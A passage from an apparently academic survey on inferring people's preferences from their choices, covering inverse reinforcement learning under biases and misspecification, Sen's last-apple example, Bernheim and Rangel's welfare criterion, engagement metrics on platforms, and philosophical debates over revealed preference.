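The two accounts lead to different forecasts of what she will do if someone tells her the truth. The analyst expects her to start leaving in about 65 per cent of months if her reward is 1.0, and expects no change if it is 2.4. An experiment that gives people accurate information can therefore help separate tastes from false beliefs, provided the information changes only their beliefs. The experiment could fail if the worker also came to resent the firm for misleading her.

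In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, Steinhardt and Evans give examples of wrong inferences that better data about the world would not fix. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, an algorithm that assumes she has full knowledge infers that she wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting his passwords, the algorithm infers that he enjoys resetting them. Forgetting is especially hard to handle because even a model that allows for limited information usually assumes that people remember what they have seen.

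### Inferring beliefs from a known reward

The analyst can also assume the reward and infer the beliefs. Sport suits this approach because the rules define winning. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2025) studies whether professional players aim their serves to the receiver's left, to the right or at the body. Rawat and Rust explain that the reward is 1 if the server wins the game and 0 otherwise, so the analyst has only to infer how the server thinks each direction affects the chance of winning. This also requires restrictions on the form of the beliefs, since a separate belief for every score and direction would leave too many unknowns.

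In game theory, a tennis server who mixes directions optimally against an equally skilled receiver should have the same chance of winning the game with every serving strategy. If one strategy worked better, the server should use it more. Anderson and colleagues tested this prediction and rejected it. They then used dynamic programming to calculate the best serving strategy and found that it would significantly raise most elite servers' chance of winning compared with the mix they actually use. According to Rawat and Rust, the team attributes the shortfall to distorted beliefs.

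However, Gauriot, Page and Wooders (2023), in *Expertise, gender, and equilibrium play*, analysed nearly half a million serves from more than 3,000 matches and found that men's win rates were very close to what the theory predicts. The two teams used different tests, so their results may not conflict directly, but this finding makes it less certain that top players have badly distorted beliefs.

The inference also depends on the assumed reward. A player who enjoys hitting an ace, or who wants to save her shoulder for the next set, may knowingly accept a slightly lower chance of winning the game. An analyst who has fixed the reward at 1 for a win will mistake this choice for a false belief. Records of serves can't confirm that players care only about winning the game, though the assumption is more reasonable in professional tennis than in most settings because professionals have strong reasons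 to want to win.

Laboratory experiments give the researcher more control. Rawat and Rust cite a 2025 study in which Mu and colleagues traced people's suboptimal choices to beliefs that departed from Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence. Rawat and Rust add that there is still little work on inferring rewards from the choices of people who are not fully rational, or on whether such people have irrational beliefs or are unable to optimise.

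### Modelling temptation

Some researchers choose a few well-known biases, build them into the planner, and infer their strength together with the reward. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and temptation.

They modelled temptation with hyperbolic discounting, which divides a reward that is d days away by 1 + kd, where k measures impatience. With k = 1, $110 tomorrow is worth only $55 today, so the person takes $100 now. But $110 in 31 days is worth slightly more today than $100 in 30 days ($3.44 against $3.23), so she plans to wait for the larger sum, then takes the $100 when the thirtieth day comes. With the constant discount factor β used so far, each day of delay reduces a reward's value by the same proportion, so her preference would not reverse.

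A naive planner does not foresee the reversal, while a sophisticated one does. In the team's example, a woman sets out for a vegetarian café by the shortest route, passes a doughnut shop and goes in. A perfect planner would not do this, because if she had wanted a doughnut all along, she would have gone to a closer branch of the same shop. Her behavior fits a naive planner who prefers the café when she sets out but gives in when the doughnuts are near. A sophisticated planner with the same tastes would take a longer route to avoid the shop.

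The algorithm is a form of Bayesian IRL that considers possible people who differ in tastes, beliefs, impatience, foresight and noise. She may also have taken the detour to try a noodle shop on the longer route first, not knowing it was closed. The algorithm can consider both explanations without choosing one.

In one test, the walker went to the doughnut shop twice and the café once. The algorithm gave a probability of 0.59 that she preferred the café. A version of the algorithm that didn't model temptation inferred that she preferred doughnuts and treated the café trip as noise.

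Evans and colleagues then showed the same three trips to 50 people, and 54 per cent thought she preferred the café. Chance could easily produce this split of 27 to 23, so its closeness to the algorithm's figure is weak evidence that people and the algorithm agree. Their other experiments are more informative. They showed 120 people one of the two routes, after earlier trips that suggested a taste for the café, and the participants rated temptation as the best explanation. Without the earlier trips, participants more often mentioned false beliefs or a simple preference. The algorithm identified the same three leading explanations for each route as these participants did.

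The walker was a drawing, so nobody could check whether the judges were right. The experiments therefore show that the algorithm shares some of people's normative assumptions, which is useful if those assumptions are sound. Evans and colleagues list finding another standard of success as a priority.

An algorithm can infer the wrong preferences if its model of a person leaves out a bias. Steinhardt and Evans simulated a woman who has nine days to write a paper and writes it on the last. An optimal planner would write it on the first day or never, since waiting only delays the benefit. One algorithm modeled her as an optimal planner with random noise. After six days, it assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the paper. When she finally wrote it, the algorithm attributed all her behavior to noise, and its estimate returned to roughly where it had started. An algorithm that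 also allowed for hyperbolic discounting never assigned a high probability to her not caring.

### Learning the bias from data

There are far too many biases to model each one by hand, so in 2019 Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an early version of this work, in which a flexible planner with many parameters starts close to the softmax rule and then adapts to the behaviour of a systematically irrational agent. Starting close to the softmax rule is a normative assumption, because it favours roughly rational planners over the negated ones. The other approach was to train the planner on examples where the reward is known, which works only if someone can supply them.

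Shah and colleagues also used demonstrations from several similar tasks, assuming that the same bias would appear in all of them. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) reports that Shah and colleagues concluded that learning biases this way is difficult without prior knowledge. That fits the impossibility result, since adding tasks is not enough to separate a planner from a reward.

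Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found that an analyst who knows how a person is irrational can sometimes infer the reward more accurately from that person's choices than from a perfect planner's. This is because a perfect planner often behaves the same way under many different rewards. Someone who always walks straight to the café may like doughnuts a little or not at all. The naive walker's detour shows that she likes doughnuts quite a lot, though not more than the café.

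The benefit depends on getting the bias at least roughly right. Chan and colleagues found that the inferred rewards were much worse when the analyst assumed the softmax rule for a person who was irrational in some other way, both in randomly generated decision problems and in a driving simulation. But in many cases, an analyst who knew the type of bias and misjudged its strength still did much better than one who assumed the softmax rule. When the person was short-sighted, even assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness worked better than assuming none.

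### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

No model of a person is exactly right, so it matters how quickly the inferred reward becomes less accurate as the model gets worse. In *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2023) worked out which errors the standard models can tolerate. Their analysis assumes finitely many states and actions, unlimited data, and a person whose behaviour is always possible under the analyst's model.

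The weaker of two standards of success requires the inferred reward to have the same best policies as the true reward, and the stronger requires it to rank all policies in the same order.

| Analyst's model | When the best policies come out right | When the whole ranking comes out right |
|---|---|---|
| The person always takes a best action | Only if the model is exactly right and she sometimes takes every best action | Never, even if the model is right |
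| Softmax rule with the ordinary Q | If she takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | If she follows the same rule, with any amount of noise |
| Softmax rule with the soft Q | No simple condition | If she follows the same rule, with any amount of noise |

The middle row is fairly encouraging about random error but much less so about temptation. An analyst who uses the softmax rule with the ordinary Q can find the best policies without knowing the exact shape of the noise, as long as every mistake is less likely than the right choice. This condition fails for the man who values sleep but scrolls on most nights, because his most frequent action is not his best one.

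Skalse and Abate show that none of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or wrong transition probabilities, and that the same holds for almost any natural model. For the discount factor, the only exception is an environment where actions don't affect the next state. The proof uses reward shaping. An analyst who assumes a discount factor of 0.8 cannot distinguish rewards that differ only by shaping at 0.8. If the true factor is 0.9, some of those rewards have different best policies, so the analyst may choose a reward whose best policies are wrong.

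This result requires the best policies to match exactly, and it may not hold if the analyst restricts the possible rewards in advance. In the worker's case, knowing all the other rewards determines the reward of the junior post, so shaping is no longer a problem. But an analyst who knows the worker's beliefs and assumes a discount factor of 0.8 still infers a reward of 2.4 instead of 1.0, almost the same mistake as overlooking her false hope of promotion.

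In a later paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), Skalse and Abate replaced the yes-or-no standards with a distance between rewards. To calculate it, they remove differences due to shaping, rescale both rewards to the same size and measure the gap between them. The distance runs from 0, when the rewards rank all policies in the same order, to 1. A model is robust at a given threshold if every reward that fits the person's behaviour under the model lies within that distance of the true one. Skalse and Abate conclude that very mild errors in the model can lead to very large errors in the inferred reward.

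Suppose someone chooses tea over coffee 51 per cent of the time, and a slight bias towards whichever drink is on the left changes this to 49 per cent. The rewards inferred with and without the bias rank the drinks in opposite orders, so after rescaling they are at the maximum distance of 1, although the behaviour has hardly changed. The inference error is almost harmless, because someone so close to indifferent loses little by getting the other drink. A large distance therefore does not always mean a large loss.

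Hong and colleagues are more optimistic, though they also begin with a negative theorem. It applies when actions are continuous, such as setting the angle of a steering wheel. For any set of recorded actions and any assumed model of behaviour, they can construct a person who differs arbitrarily little from the model and whose most likely actions are the recorded ones. Yet the squared error in that person's inferred reward is more than half the largest that the range of possible rewards allows. But the construction is artificial, because it changes the person's behaviour at exactly the actions in the data.

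Their positive theorem rules out such cases with two conditions. First, unlimited confusion between rewards must not arise, so they assume that a single reward fits best. Second, both the true and the assumed policies must be strongly log-concave in the reward parameters. Roughly, this means that raising the reward for chocolate never makes someone who already prefers it switch to vanilla, and that the choice probabilities always respond noticeably to the parameters. Then

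expected squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence between the two policies

The divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, averaged over the states the person visits. The constant c measures how strongly the log-probabilities curve as the parameters change. When the conditions hold, the bound on the error shrinks as the model of the person improves.

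The guarantee can be weak. In a one-off softmax choice between two options, c is at most the product of the two choice probabilities. If the possible rewards include one under which the person picks an option 1.4 per cent of the time, c is at most 0.014 and the multiplier 2/c is at least 145. Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence when the person is too short-sighted or has false beliefs. The bound for false beliefs grows with 1/(1 − β)², which is 100 at a discount factor β of 0.9 and 10,000 at 0.99, so it may exclude very little for patient people.

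Skalse and Abate object that in most real problems many rewards fit equally well, and that nobody knows when strong log-concavity holds. They also object to measuring error by the squared difference between rewards, because this difference doesn't track how rewards rank policies. Doubling every reward changes the numbers but leaves the ranking the same. A very small reward is also numerically close to its negative, even though the two rank policies in opposite orders. Hong and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and give a simple navigation problem in which log-concavity fails.

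Experiments by Hong and colleagues support the optimistic view for modest biases. They simulated people moving through grids, who could stop at a nearby reward or take a riskier path to a better one. The simulated people either overestimated their control over where they moved or were short-sighted. Small errors in the model of their behavior led to small errors in the inferred reward.

They also asked ten people to play Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The team trained a program to imitate the players and treated it as the true human policy. The analyst had to infer the pad's position, starting with a model in which people fly almost perfectly. As the team blended more of the imitation into that model, the inferred position became steadily more accurate.

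This test was favourable because only one number was unknown and each improved model included more of the correct answer. Researchers improving a model of real people have no correct answer to mix in, and they may fix one bias while leaving another that shifts the inferred reward in the opposite direction.

Checking predictions may not reveal such an error either. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to reach an important goal on the hundredth. A model in which she enjoys boring work predicts her actions correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A model that includes the goal could get all 100 right, but if it is slightly wrong about how she pursues the goal, it might get fewer than 99. An analyst who picks the model with the better predictions would then wrongly conclude that she enjoys boring work.

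## What must be assumed about the situation in which people choose?

An analyst with a good model of a person's biases and beliefs still has to describe the situation in which the person chooses. This means listing the options, deciding which of them the person noticed, and deciding which differences between outcomes count. A record of behaviour contains only what the person did, so the analyst has to supply the alternatives, and a different list can make the same record evidence for a different preference. Most of this seemed too obvious to mention in the examples so far, where Ruth could buy any fruit she could afford and Harold Zurcher could keep an engine or replace it.

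### The last apple

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, quote one of Sen's examples. A guest at dinner can have the last apple in the basket or nothing, and she takes nothing. If the basket had held two apples, she would have taken one.

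The guest likes apples but thinks it rude to take the last one. She can take nothing (x), take the first apple (y) or, when there is a second apple, take that one (z). She picks x from {x, y} and y from {x, y, z}. This violates the weak axiom of revealed preference, since she has chosen each of x and y over the other. Her behaviour is sensible, but no ranking of the three options fits both choices.

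The contradiction disappears if the analyst describes the options more fully. With one apple in the basket, the person choosing can take the last apple or nothing. With two, she can take an apple and leave one for somebody else. Both her choices fit a ranking in which taking an apple and leaving one comes first, taking nothing comes second and taking the last apple comes third.

A longer menu can also change what a person believes. Bhattacharyya, Pattanaik and Xu (2009), in *Choice, internal consistency, and rationality*, recount an example by Luce and Raiffa. A customer orders fish when the menu offers only fish and steak, then switches to steak when he hears that it also has frogs' legs and snails. He thinks only good restaurants serve frogs' legs, and only good restaurants know how to cook steak.

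Bhattacharyya and colleagues separate the two cases by asking whether one can state the person's concern without mentioning the menu. The customer wants a well-cooked steak, whatever else the kitchen offers, but the guest's concern about taking "the last apple" can't be stated without referring to the rest of the basket. The difference affects predictions. If a friend told the customer that the restaurant was good, he would order steak from the short menu. Telling the guest that the apple was delicious would not make her take it.

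### The cost of redescribing options

Bhattacharyya and colleagues turn this kind of repair into a general method. For each option, the analyst decides which changes of menu are relevant to choosing it, and treats it as a new option when the menu changes in one of those ways. They prove that this can make inconsistent choices consistent, but never the reverse.

At the extreme, if every change of menu counts as relevant, an apple from a basket of one and an apple from a basket of two are different options, and the two menus have no options in common. The consistency conditions compare choices between the same options on different menus, so no behaviour could violate them. Ruth, who contradicted herself over apples and pears, would pass Afriat's test if the analyst counted Monday's fruit and Friday's fruit as different goods.

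Bossert and Suzumura propose a narrower repair that leaves the options as they are and lists the cases in which a norm forbids choosing a particular option from a particular menu. The guest's choice then only has to be the best of the options the norm allows. Bhattacharyya and colleagues object that people do not always obey norms. Someone who loves mangoes and has not eaten one for five years may take the last mango, though he would leave the last pear. Bossert and Suzumura also allow almost any list of forbidden choices, so an analyst could make any behaviour fit by declaring that a norm forbade whatever the person rejected.

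The analyst therefore needs some limit on redescription. Hudík notes in *When x Becomes xү* that choice theorists have no systematic rule for deciding when options on two menus are the same, and rely on intuition. For much the same reason, Bhattacharyya and colleagues accept that their method does not answer Sen. Whether the last apple is a different option depends on the guest's motives, which are part of what the observer wanted to learn from her choices.

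Observers can still test a proposed description on new choices, unless it was made up for one dinner and predicts nothing about the next. If the guest's rule is never to take the last fruit of its kind, she should also leave a single pear but take one of two plums.

### States and features

IRL researchers face the same problem when they define states and features. The guest might attend many dinners, half with one apple in the basket and half with two, and take an apple 10 per cent of the time when there is one and 90 per cent when there are two. If the state leaves out the number of apples, a softmax model fits best when taking an apple has the same reward as taking nothing. The analyst would conclude that she doesn't care about apples and picks at random. If the state includes the number, the fitted reward for taking the last apple is 2.2 lower than for taking nothing, and the reward for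 taking one of two is 2.2 higher.

The softmax rule cannot produce this pattern unless the state records the number of apples. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that the rule obeys the independence of irrelevant alternatives, which means that the relative chances of choosing two options do not depend on what else is on offer. They criticise AI researchers for treating people's preferences as independent of context.

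Researchers let the reward depend on only a few features, because an unrestricted reward over everything in the state would fit whatever a person does. Their choice of features limits what they can infer. For example, a woman who installs solar panels may care about sustainability, saving money, both, or neither. An analyst whose only feature is the amount of carbon saved will infer that she cares about the climate, even if she only wanted lower bills.

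Liscio, Siebert and colleagues (2024), in *Value Preferences Estimation and Disambiguation in Hybrid Participatory Systems*, tried to reduce this ambiguity by also using people's reasons. In a survey on energy policy in a Dutch municipality, 1,376 residents each divided 100 points among six policies, and 876 of them explained at least one of their choices in writing. Liscio and colleagues estimated people's values from the choices, the explanations or both. Their estimates agreed better with those of human evaluators when the method gave priority to the explanations wherever these conflicted with the choices. This suggests that the explanations contain useful information, but the evaluators may simply have shared the method's assumption that people mean what they write.

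### Options that a person did not notice

*Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2021) describes a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts with flashy packaging. She hasn't noticed that the shop also sells a cheaper, plainer packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes she compared the two will infer that she likes flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

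Suppose the robot starts with two equally likely hypotheses, that the flashy packet is worth 2 more to her than the plain one or that it is worth 2 less. Under the softmax rule, she would buy the flashy packet 88 per cent of the time in the first case and 12 per cent in the second. After seeing her buy it once, the robot assigns a probability of 0.88 to the first hypothesis, and after three purchases more than 0.99. But if she only ever saw the flashy packet, she would have bought it under either hypothesis. The probability should then stay at 0.5 however many times she buys it, but a robot that assumes she saw both packets will become more confident with each purchase.

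Freedman and colleagues measured the effects of such mistakes in simulations. A simulated person demonstrated the best route she had considered across a grid containing lava, and a robot inferred her rewards using a mistaken list of the routes she had considered. For each of the five kinds of mistake they tested, the median loss in the robot's later performance was zero. But some losses were very large when the robot's list left out routes she had considered and included the best route, which she had not considered. In the worst cases, the robot inferred the opposite of her true rewards.

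In a separate simulation, the person considered only routes that ended at the goal, so she had to cross some lava. The robot assumed that she had also considered and rejected a route that avoided the lava and ended elsewhere, so the rewards it inferred were badly wrong.

Freedman and colleagues also prove that harmful and helpful mistakes cancel out on average under two conditions. The person must make the same choice from either list, and the case with the two lists swapped must be equally likely. These conditions will rarely hold when people are inattentive, because people are more likely to overlook options the analyst has listed than to consider options the analyst has left out, and noticing a better option would often change their choice.

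To tell whether a shopper ignored an option or rejected it, the analyst needs data in which attention and value vary separately. If the shopper buys the plain packet one time in ten, her purchases at one price fit two explanations. She may always see both packets and value the flashy one 2.2 more, or she may value them equally but notice the plain one only one time in five and buy it on half of those occasions.

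If the shop then cuts the price of the plain packet by an amount worth 2 to her, she will buy it 45 per cent of the time under the first account and 18 per cent under the second. However far the price falls, the second account never predicts more than 20 per cent. If the shop instead moves the plain packet to where she cannot miss it, the first account predicts no change, while the second predicts that she will buy it half the time.

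Both tests work only if we assume that the price cut does not attract her attention, as a bright sticker would, and that the new position does not raise her opinion of the packet. Records of what a person looked at, such as the pages she opened in an online shop, are more direct evidence of attention, although she may open a page without taking in its contents.

### Defaults and incomplete rankings

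One approach is to use only the comparisons that stay the same across settings, without explaining why other choices vary. *Beyond Revealed Preference* (Bernheim and Rangel, 2008) proposes a version of this. It divides a situation into a set of available options, X, and an ancillary condition, d, which is a feature of the setting that may affect what the person chooses but that a planner would not count as relevant when judging the result. Examples are which option is the default, how the options are presented and when the person chooses.

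Write C(X,d) for the options she is willing to choose in that situation. Then x ranks above y, written x P* y, when

y is not in C(X,d) for any situation (X,d) in which both x and y are available.

In words, she never chooses y when she could have x.

In a hypothetical example, an employer offers a cheap pension fund, a fund with the same investments but higher fees, and no pension. An employee who doesn't return a form gets the default option.

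| Options | Default | What she ends up with |
|---|---|---|
| Cheap, dear, none | None | None |
| Cheap, dear, none | Cheap | Cheap |
| Cheap, dear, none | Dear | Cheap |
| Cheap, none | None | None |
| Cheap, none | Cheap | Cheap |
| Dear, none | None | None |
| Dear, none | Dear | Dear |
| Cheap, dear | Either | Cheap |

She never ends up with the expensive fund when the cheap one is available, so P* ranks the cheap fund higher. She has sometimes chosen the cheap fund over no pension and sometimes no pension over the cheap fund, so P* does not rank those two. The same is true of the expensive fund and no pension. A planner can therefore say that the employer should drop the expensive fund if it offers the cheap one, but cannot say whether it should enrol people by default.

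P* can leave options unranked, but it cannot contain a cycle. Suppose it ranked a above b, b above c and c above a. Offered all three, she would have to choose one, but she never chooses a when c is available, b when a is available, or c when b is available. The same argument rules out cycles of any length, provided that the situations considered include every finite set of options and that she always chooses something. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that P* makes the finest distinctions possible without ever overruling one of her choices.

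An analyst who assumes more can infer more about the pension. One such assumption is that defaults matter only because forms take effort. When the expensive fund is the default, the person choosing has to return a form to get either the cheap fund or no pension. She picks the cheap fund, so under this assumption she prefers it to no pension. When no pension is the default, she stays without one, so the difference is worth no more to her than the effort of the form. But if she stayed because she never opened the letter, she could be losing a great deal.

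Bernheim and Rangel allow the analyst to exclude situations in which choices are a poor guide, for instance because somebody confused or manipulated the person. If the analyst excludes every case in which no pension was the default, P* ranks the cheap fund first, the expensive fund second and no pension last. The choices cannot justify this exclusion, so the analyst needs other evidence, such as whether she opened the letter. Some exclusions may be unavoidable because, as Bernheim and Rangel concede, if every conceivable situation counted, people's choices might conflict so often that they would offer almost no guidance.

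The proposal must also distinguish the features of an option from the features of the setting. Bernheim and Rangel suggest asking whether a feature would stay the same if a planner chose for the person. A red car would still be red, so its colour belongs to the option. The time at which the person chooses belongs to the setting, so P* leaves sleep and scrolling unranked if the man who scrolls at midnight would lock his phone away when asked at noon.

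Under this test, the rudeness of taking the last apple belongs to the setting, because Sen's guest would be rude if she took it herself but not if the host put it on her plate. P* therefore does not rank having an apple against having nothing, since she has chosen each when the other was available. The fuller description made her choices consistent, but it does not tell the host whether to serve her the apple.

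### When more engagement means less benefit

Online platforms often treat each further post or video a user views as a sign that she prefers staying to leaving. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user who often goes on to the next item without considering whether to leave. The platform in the model is run only to benefit its users, so any harm comes from misreading their behaviour rather than from pursuing profit.

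The model divides the user into an impulsive "system 1" and a forward-looking "system 2". Each item appeals to system 1 with probability p, which Kleinberg and colleagues call the content's moreishness. If it does, the user automatically views the next item. Otherwise, system 2 decides whether to stay. After each item, system 2 remains interested with probability q. While system 2 is interested, each item is worth v to it on average. The time spent on any item would be worth W elsewhere.

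System 2's interest lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each brings a net benefit of v − W. After that, system 1 keeps her there for another p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs her W and brings nothing. So

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to visit at all, and stays away if the expected benefit is negative. The following figures set W to 1:

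| Content | v | q | p | Items per session | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2 | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Interesting for longer | 2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Padded | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Slightly more moreish | 2 | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |

Three of these sessions last ten items on average, but their benefits are 10, 2 and 0. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content with the longest sessions doesn't give users the most benefit, then either it is more moreish than the best content, or it holds system 2's interest for longer but is worth less per item. The second case requires no temptation. Their example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough.

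If the platform can change only the moreishness, maximising session length reduces the user's benefit to zero. Any further increase in moreishness makes her quit, so the platform would see engagement climb steadily and then collapse.

Moreish content can be good for her if it is also more valuable. Suppose v rises with moreishness, with v = 2 + 0.8p, while q stays at 0.8. Her benefit then rises from 5 to a peak of 6 at p = 0.5. Sessions are longest at about p = 0.9, where they average 13.6 items and her benefit is again zero.

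Even unlimited data on session lengths cannot show which kind of content a platform has, because swapping p and q leaves the distribution of session lengths unchanged. If items are worth 4, for example, content with q = 0.8 and p = 0.5 gives a benefit of 14 and content with q = 0.5 and p = 0.8 gives a benefit of 2, but sessions average six items in both cases.

Kleinberg and colleagues suggest asking users after each session how satisfied they were. In the model, once sessions are long enough, satisfaction rises with session length if q is greater than p and falls if q is less than p. The survey can therefore distinguish cases that session lengths cannot, as long as the answers reflect system 2's view. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that system 2's preferences are the user's actual ones.

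The model also shows why a break might help. Suppose we replace one item in five in the moreish feed with a reminder to take a break. Each reminder takes as long as any other item, has no value or appeal, and leaves system 2's interest intact. Sessions shorten from nine items to about eight, and the benefit rises from 1 to about 2. In the original feed, which was not moreish, the same reminders would reduce the benefit from 5 to 3.75.

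These results come from a model, not from measurements of real users. As motivation, Kleinberg and colleagues cite experiments in which people who stayed off social media were no less happy than before, and some seemed happier. Their basic model can explain why people were no less happy, since a visit may bring almost no benefit. It does not explain why some seemed happier, because system 2 correctly predicts the average benefit of a visit and never chooses to visit when that benefit is negative. A user who is better off staying away must be misjudging what her visits will be like, or visiting without having decided to.

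## Does an inferred reward describe a disposition to choose or an evaluation?

Two analysts can agree about a person's options, beliefs and biases, fit the same reward function, and still disagree about what it describes. For the worker waiting for a promotion, the action value of staying in the soft model is about 4.3 higher than that of leaving. One analyst takes this to mean only that she is very likely to stay, and that this likelihood would change in a particular way if her circumstances did. The other takes it to mean that she judges staying to be better. Philosophers of economics have argued for decades about which of these economists mean by "preference", and most of their arguments also apply to IRL.

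### Preference as a pattern of choices

Decancq notes in *Taking Preferences Seriously* that the economists Faruk Gul and Wolfgang Pesendorfer, who defend what they call "mindless economics", equate maximising utility with choosing. Clarke gives a more careful version of this view in *Preferences and Positivist Methodology in Economics*. On Clarke's account, an economist who writes that Eve likes lobster at least as much as steak is using shorthand for the claim that, in some circumstance, Eve would choose lobster when steak was also on the menu. The circumstance can be hypothetical, so the shorthand covers menus she will never see. Clarke compares it to a map on which a blue line between London and Bristol represents a motorway. People can use the map without believing that motorways are blue. In the same way, an economist can use preferences to describe choices without claiming that preferences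 in the everyday sense are just choices.

The main reason for reading models this way is that a model can predict someone's choices correctly even if it misdescribes his mind. Clarke imagines Adam, who compulsively buys kitchenware that he has no use for and doesn't enjoy. A model that gives Adam a taste for kitchenware misdescribes him, but it may accurately predict what he buys each month and how a tax would change his purchases. The model is therefore suitable for studying the tax but not for studying Adam's mind.

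This reading allows for psychological evidence. In another of Clarke's examples, Conor chooses between bundles of x cans of Coke and y cans of Pepsi as if he were maximising ⅔ ln(x) + ⅓ ln(y). Finding the weight of ⅔ takes a year of experiments. If the electrical response of a person's skin to a drink of Coke predicted the weight, researchers could estimate it with far less work, but the weight would still describe only what Conor would choose. An analyst who reads rewards as dispositions can use interviews or brain scans as evidence if they help predict choices.

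IRL suits the dispositional reading well. Under the softmax rule, the difference between two action values is the log odds of choosing one action over the other, so within a single state it says nothing that the choice probabilities do not. The rewards add information about other circumstances. With the worker's original rewards, and assuming that she knows her chances, the model predicts:

| Monthly chance of promotion | Monthly chance that she leaves |
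|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4% |
| 5% | 26% |
| 0% | 65% |

The same few rewards also give a prediction for every other probability of promotion. On the dispositional reading, a reward function is only a compact record of how the odds of each choice would change with the circumstances. A physicist who measures a spring's stiffness makes a similar claim about how far it would stretch under different weights.

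### Preference as an evaluation

Hausman (2012) argues that preferences are "total subjective comparative evaluations". They are comparative because they rank alternatives, and subjective because they rank them as the person understands them. Wanting something, by contrast, doesn't require comparing it to anything. Preferences are total because they include everything that influences a person's choice except her beliefs and the limits on what she can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also treats preferences as subjective comparative evaluations.

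Hausman's best-known argument against defining preference by choice, which Decancq quotes, uses the end of *Romeo and Juliet*. Romeo finds Juliet in a tomb, apparently dead, and takes poison. She has only taken a potion that imitates death, so his actual options are to die or to elope with her. If choice defined preference, taking the poison would mean that Romeo prefers death to a life with Juliet, which he doesn't. Hausman concludes that choices reveal preferences only to someone who knows the chooser's beliefs.

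His other main argument is that people have preferences between things they cannot choose between. A voter's preference about who wins helps to explain her vote, although she cannot choose the winner. In game theory, a player's best first move can depend on how she ranks outcomes that only her opponent can select. A theory that limited preferences to the objects of choice could not describe such a game.

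Beck (2024), in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory*, adds that a preference cannot be the choice it is meant to explain, because a choice cannot cause itself. Suppose a woman picks coffee over tea, and would also pick an even chance of coffee over an even chance of tea. If her preference were simply her choice, changing the first choice should change the second. But if someone jogs her arm so that she picks up the tea, she will still choose the chance of coffee. Changing both choices requires changing whatever produces them, which Beck takes to be her preference.

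The Markov decision process has the same structure. In the example with the two rewards A and B, the worker in the new job cycles half the time and takes the bus otherwise. If a broken bicycle forces her onto the bus for a month, she will go back to cycling half the time once it is fixed. If cycling becomes less pleasant for her, she will cycle less from then on. The reward therefore acts as a common cause of her choices within the model, but this does not show that anything in the worker corresponds to it. An analyst who reads rewards as shorthand can say that lowering the reward for cycling represents a change from one disposition to another.

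Vredenburgh (2020), in *A unificationist defence of revealed preferences*, responds to the argument about causes by rejecting the view of explanation it relies on. On the unificationist view, a theory explains by bringing many facts under a few patterns. By that standard, a handful of rewards that predict the worker's behaviour at every chance of promotion explain quite a lot.

Beck thinks an account of choices is incomplete without the mechanism that produces them. Suppose an observer sees a woman only on ordinary days, when she always drinks coffee, and never before an important meeting, when she would drink tea to stay calm. A utility function that always ranks coffee above tea fits every observed choice but misdescribes what produces them. This is a good objection to anyone who identifies preferences with actual choices. It does not affect Clarke, who also counts the choices the woman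 would make on unobserved days and so would reject that utility function too.

### Romeo's options

Defenders of revealed preference can answer the Romeo example by describing his options as he saw them. Thoma's *In defence of revealed preference theory* (2020) accepts what she calls a limited mentalism, in which the analyst has to consult a person's beliefs to identify their options but can then treat preference as choice among those options. On this account, Romeo chose death over life without Juliet, and it is not odd to say that he preferred death.

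Clarke (2020), in *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics*, makes a similar point about the word "choice". Eve walks into a café and hears Beyoncé. She would have heard Aerosmith in the café next door. She has chosen Beyoncé over Aerosmith if choosing is only a matter of where her body goes, but not in the ordinary sense, because she didn't know what either café was playing. Likewise, Romeo did not choose death over eloping in the ordinary sense.

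Thoma's rule is that the description of an option should include any perceived feature that would change what the person chooses. Beck replies that a feature changes her choice because she cares about it, so the analyst still needs the same information about motives and has only renamed it. Beck is right that both sides would look for the same facts. But an experimenter could vary a woman's schedule and discover that meetings make her switch from coffee to tea, without any theory of why. So the objection does not show that the facts are about evaluations.

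The reply has a drawback, as an example from Francesco Guala shows. Vincent goes to Pizza Bella Napoli because he prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but wrongly thinks it is closed, so he goes to Pizza Bella Napoli. If their beliefs help define their options, the two men have made different choices, though an onlooker would see them do the same thing. Hausman points out that choices are then no longer observable. That would have troubled Samuelson, who wanted to do without mental states, but it needn't trouble Clarke, who never claimed that economists can observe choices without any psychological theory.

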